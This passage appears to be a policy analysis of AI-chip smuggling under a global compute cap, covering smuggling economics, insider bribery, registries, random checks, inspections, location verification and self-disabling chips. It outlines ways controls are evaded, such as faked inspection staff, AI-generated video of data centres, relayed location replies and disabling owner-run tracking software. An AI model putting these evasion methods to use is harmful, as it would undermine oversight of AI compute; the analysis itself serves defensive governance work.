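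The potential profits are a reason to expect a large leak. Based on the court cases, the expected punishment for a large ring works out to a few thousand dollars per server. A gain of $500,000 to $2.1 million per server would be far larger, and governments could not make up the difference just by lengthening prison terms.

But high prices aren't enough for smuggling, which also requires routes and a supply of chips. In 2026 the markup on a B300 server in China rose at least tenfold, yet traders described losing their best routes and moving to worse ones. Under a cap, there would also be far fewer new chips to find.

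At those prices, smugglers could also pay for help from insiders, who were central to the largest alleged schemes. A group that gained $2.1 million on each of 100 servers could spend $20 million on bribes and keep nine-tenths of the money. No realistic salary for a warehouse manager or inspector could match bribes of that size.

The usual defence against a corrupt manager is to have several parties count the same goods. If the factory, the carrier, the buyer and an inspector all file separate records, the manager cannot falsify all of them. With only 150 new servers a day, inspectors could check every server rather than a sample. This would work well for new chips, but poorly for the tens of millions of H100-equivalents that companies bought before anyone was counting.

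Governments are the hardest buyers to stop. They can issue genuine papers for false purposes, keep inspectors out of military sites and protect the people who do the buying. Russia's chip imports, measured by weight, did not fall much despite sanctions, partly because its own customs officers did not want to stop them. International inspectors also failed to detect Iraq's nuclear-weapons work in the 1980s, which Avellar and Grunewald blame partly on a system built around mechanical inspections of facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country.

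Ansari replies that an agreement between states needs chips that show when someone has tampered with them, but the chips need not be tamper-proof. Other governments could then respond, if they were willing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to go as far as sabotaging AI projects that threaten them. The threat of sabotage might deter a government from building a large cluster, but it is less likely to deter one from quietly acquiring a few thousand chips, because its rivals might never find out.

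A leakage rate of 1% or less seems achievable for new chips if the main producing countries cooperate and inspectors count chips at the factory. This is a judgement based on the differences described here, since nobody has run such a system. To reach 10%, smugglers would probably need help from a government or from senior insiders at a major manufacturer. There is much less reason for confidence about preventing leakage from the existing stock. If 1% of that stock disappeared, the loss would be 500,000 H100e, the same amount as five years of 10% leakage from new production.

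### Registries, inspections and location checks

Most of the proposed tools would help authorities find out about a diverted chip, not stop it on the way.

| Tool | Effect on detection | Effect on interception | Likely effect on the black-market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with random checks | Large, if the registry is complete | Small | Up, as suppliers get caught sooner |
| On-site inspections | Large at declared sites, none at hidden ones | Small | Up a little |
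| Location software that the owner runs | Faster warning once chips are installed | None in transit | Up a little |
| Chips that need a renewed licence to run | Large | The chip arrives but does not work | Down for these chips, up for older ones without the lock |

#### Registries and random checks

If 0.1% of registered chips had gone missing, inspectors would need to check about 2,300 at random for a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. Checking that many is manageable even for a worldwide registry, but the result is only as reliable as the records.

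Ordinary replacements could hide a leak of that size. If owners everywhere replaced 0.45% of their chips a year, the rate at the US supercomputing centre, replacements would outnumber the missing chips by more than four to one. Owners would have to report each replacement and hand in the failed chip. Otherwise, equipment failure would become the standard explanation for missing chips.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials choose chips at random and ask their owners to bring them to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. It would be less effective against a hidden site in the same city, which a global cap would also have to catch. Staff would have to check for swapped serial numbers and fake chips. A global cap would also need offices that other governments trusted more than a US embassy.

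#### Inspections

Inspectors have to check people as well as machines. Prosecutors say one of the Super Micro defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective, but they want inspectors to confirm in advance who will meet them and to test that the equipment works. They consider video inspections cheaper but weaker, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that does not exist.

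#### Location checks

A chip can also help verify its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the round trip. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may be due to either distance or a busy network.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100. The method works only when a chip is installed and connected, so it would not detect that a server had disappeared between the factory and the data centre until the buyer failed to switch it on.

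Network delays limit how accurately reply times can show a chip's location. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond the checker allows for honest delays lets a cheater understate the chip's distance by about 100 km. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that the reply does not pass through equipment the owner controls. In their simulations, this system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away, while ordinary 5G did so only from 2,000 km. They simulated only one device on an otherwise idle network and did not build the hardware. The radio could also be built only into new chips.

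Nvidia already has simpler software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

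The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which probably provide less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. These figures describe the chips it covers, not the diverted chips it has found. The new requirement does not apply to American cloud companies or to distributors with servers in a warehouse.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the owner runs this software and can disable or remove it. Making it compulsory helps, because a customer whose chips stop reporting would have to explain why, and Nvidia could refuse to sell that customer more. That threat matters to a cloud company that plans to keep growing, but not to a front company that has already shipped its servers to China.

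The requirement may still be easy to introduce. Fleet Intelligence is free, and a sales executive at a US server company with customers in Malaysia said the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped get its customers' orders approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Honest customers are likely to comply first, which would leave officials with a shorter list of customers who haven't.

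Early warning would matter most against large rings. A ring that delivers 100 servers a month would deliver 2,900 in 29 months, about the time it took to bring charges in the Super Micro case, but only 200 if authorities stopped it after two months. Preventing the other 2,700 deliveries would matter far more than the added deterrence. If three people each faced ten years in prison, with a 25% chance of conviction and a cost of $1 million for each year served, stopping the ring early would raise the expected punishment from about $2,600 a server to $37,500. Even certain conviction would raise it only to $150,000, well below the gains in the example of a capped market.

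#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would turn some of these checks into law. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be location signals from the chip, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that periodic audits would also count. It objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so owners could have time to move chips before the auditors arrived.

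The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

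In early December 2026 the bill was still not law, but its supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December. Even if the chip bill passes, it will cover only chips that leave the United States or move within and between foreign countries. A global cap would also have to cover chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

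#### Chips that switch themselves off

After a smuggler has delivered a chip, the only substitute for seizing it would be a design that makes the chip stop working without permission. In Rajaraman and colleagues' design, each location check the chip passes lets it keep computing for a short time. One failed check pauses the chip until it passes another, and nine failures in 1,000 checks raise an alarm, so an honest owner with a poor connection loses little.

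Such a lock would lower the price of smuggled chips instead of raising it. A buyer who thought a $2.5 million server had an even chance of shutting down on arrival would pay perhaps half as much for it. Older chips without the lock would become more valuable, and some smugglers would switch to them.

These locks are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computing would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough of them were in use. A cap that began before then would spend most or all of its first five years relying on registries, inspectors and software that owners can switch off.
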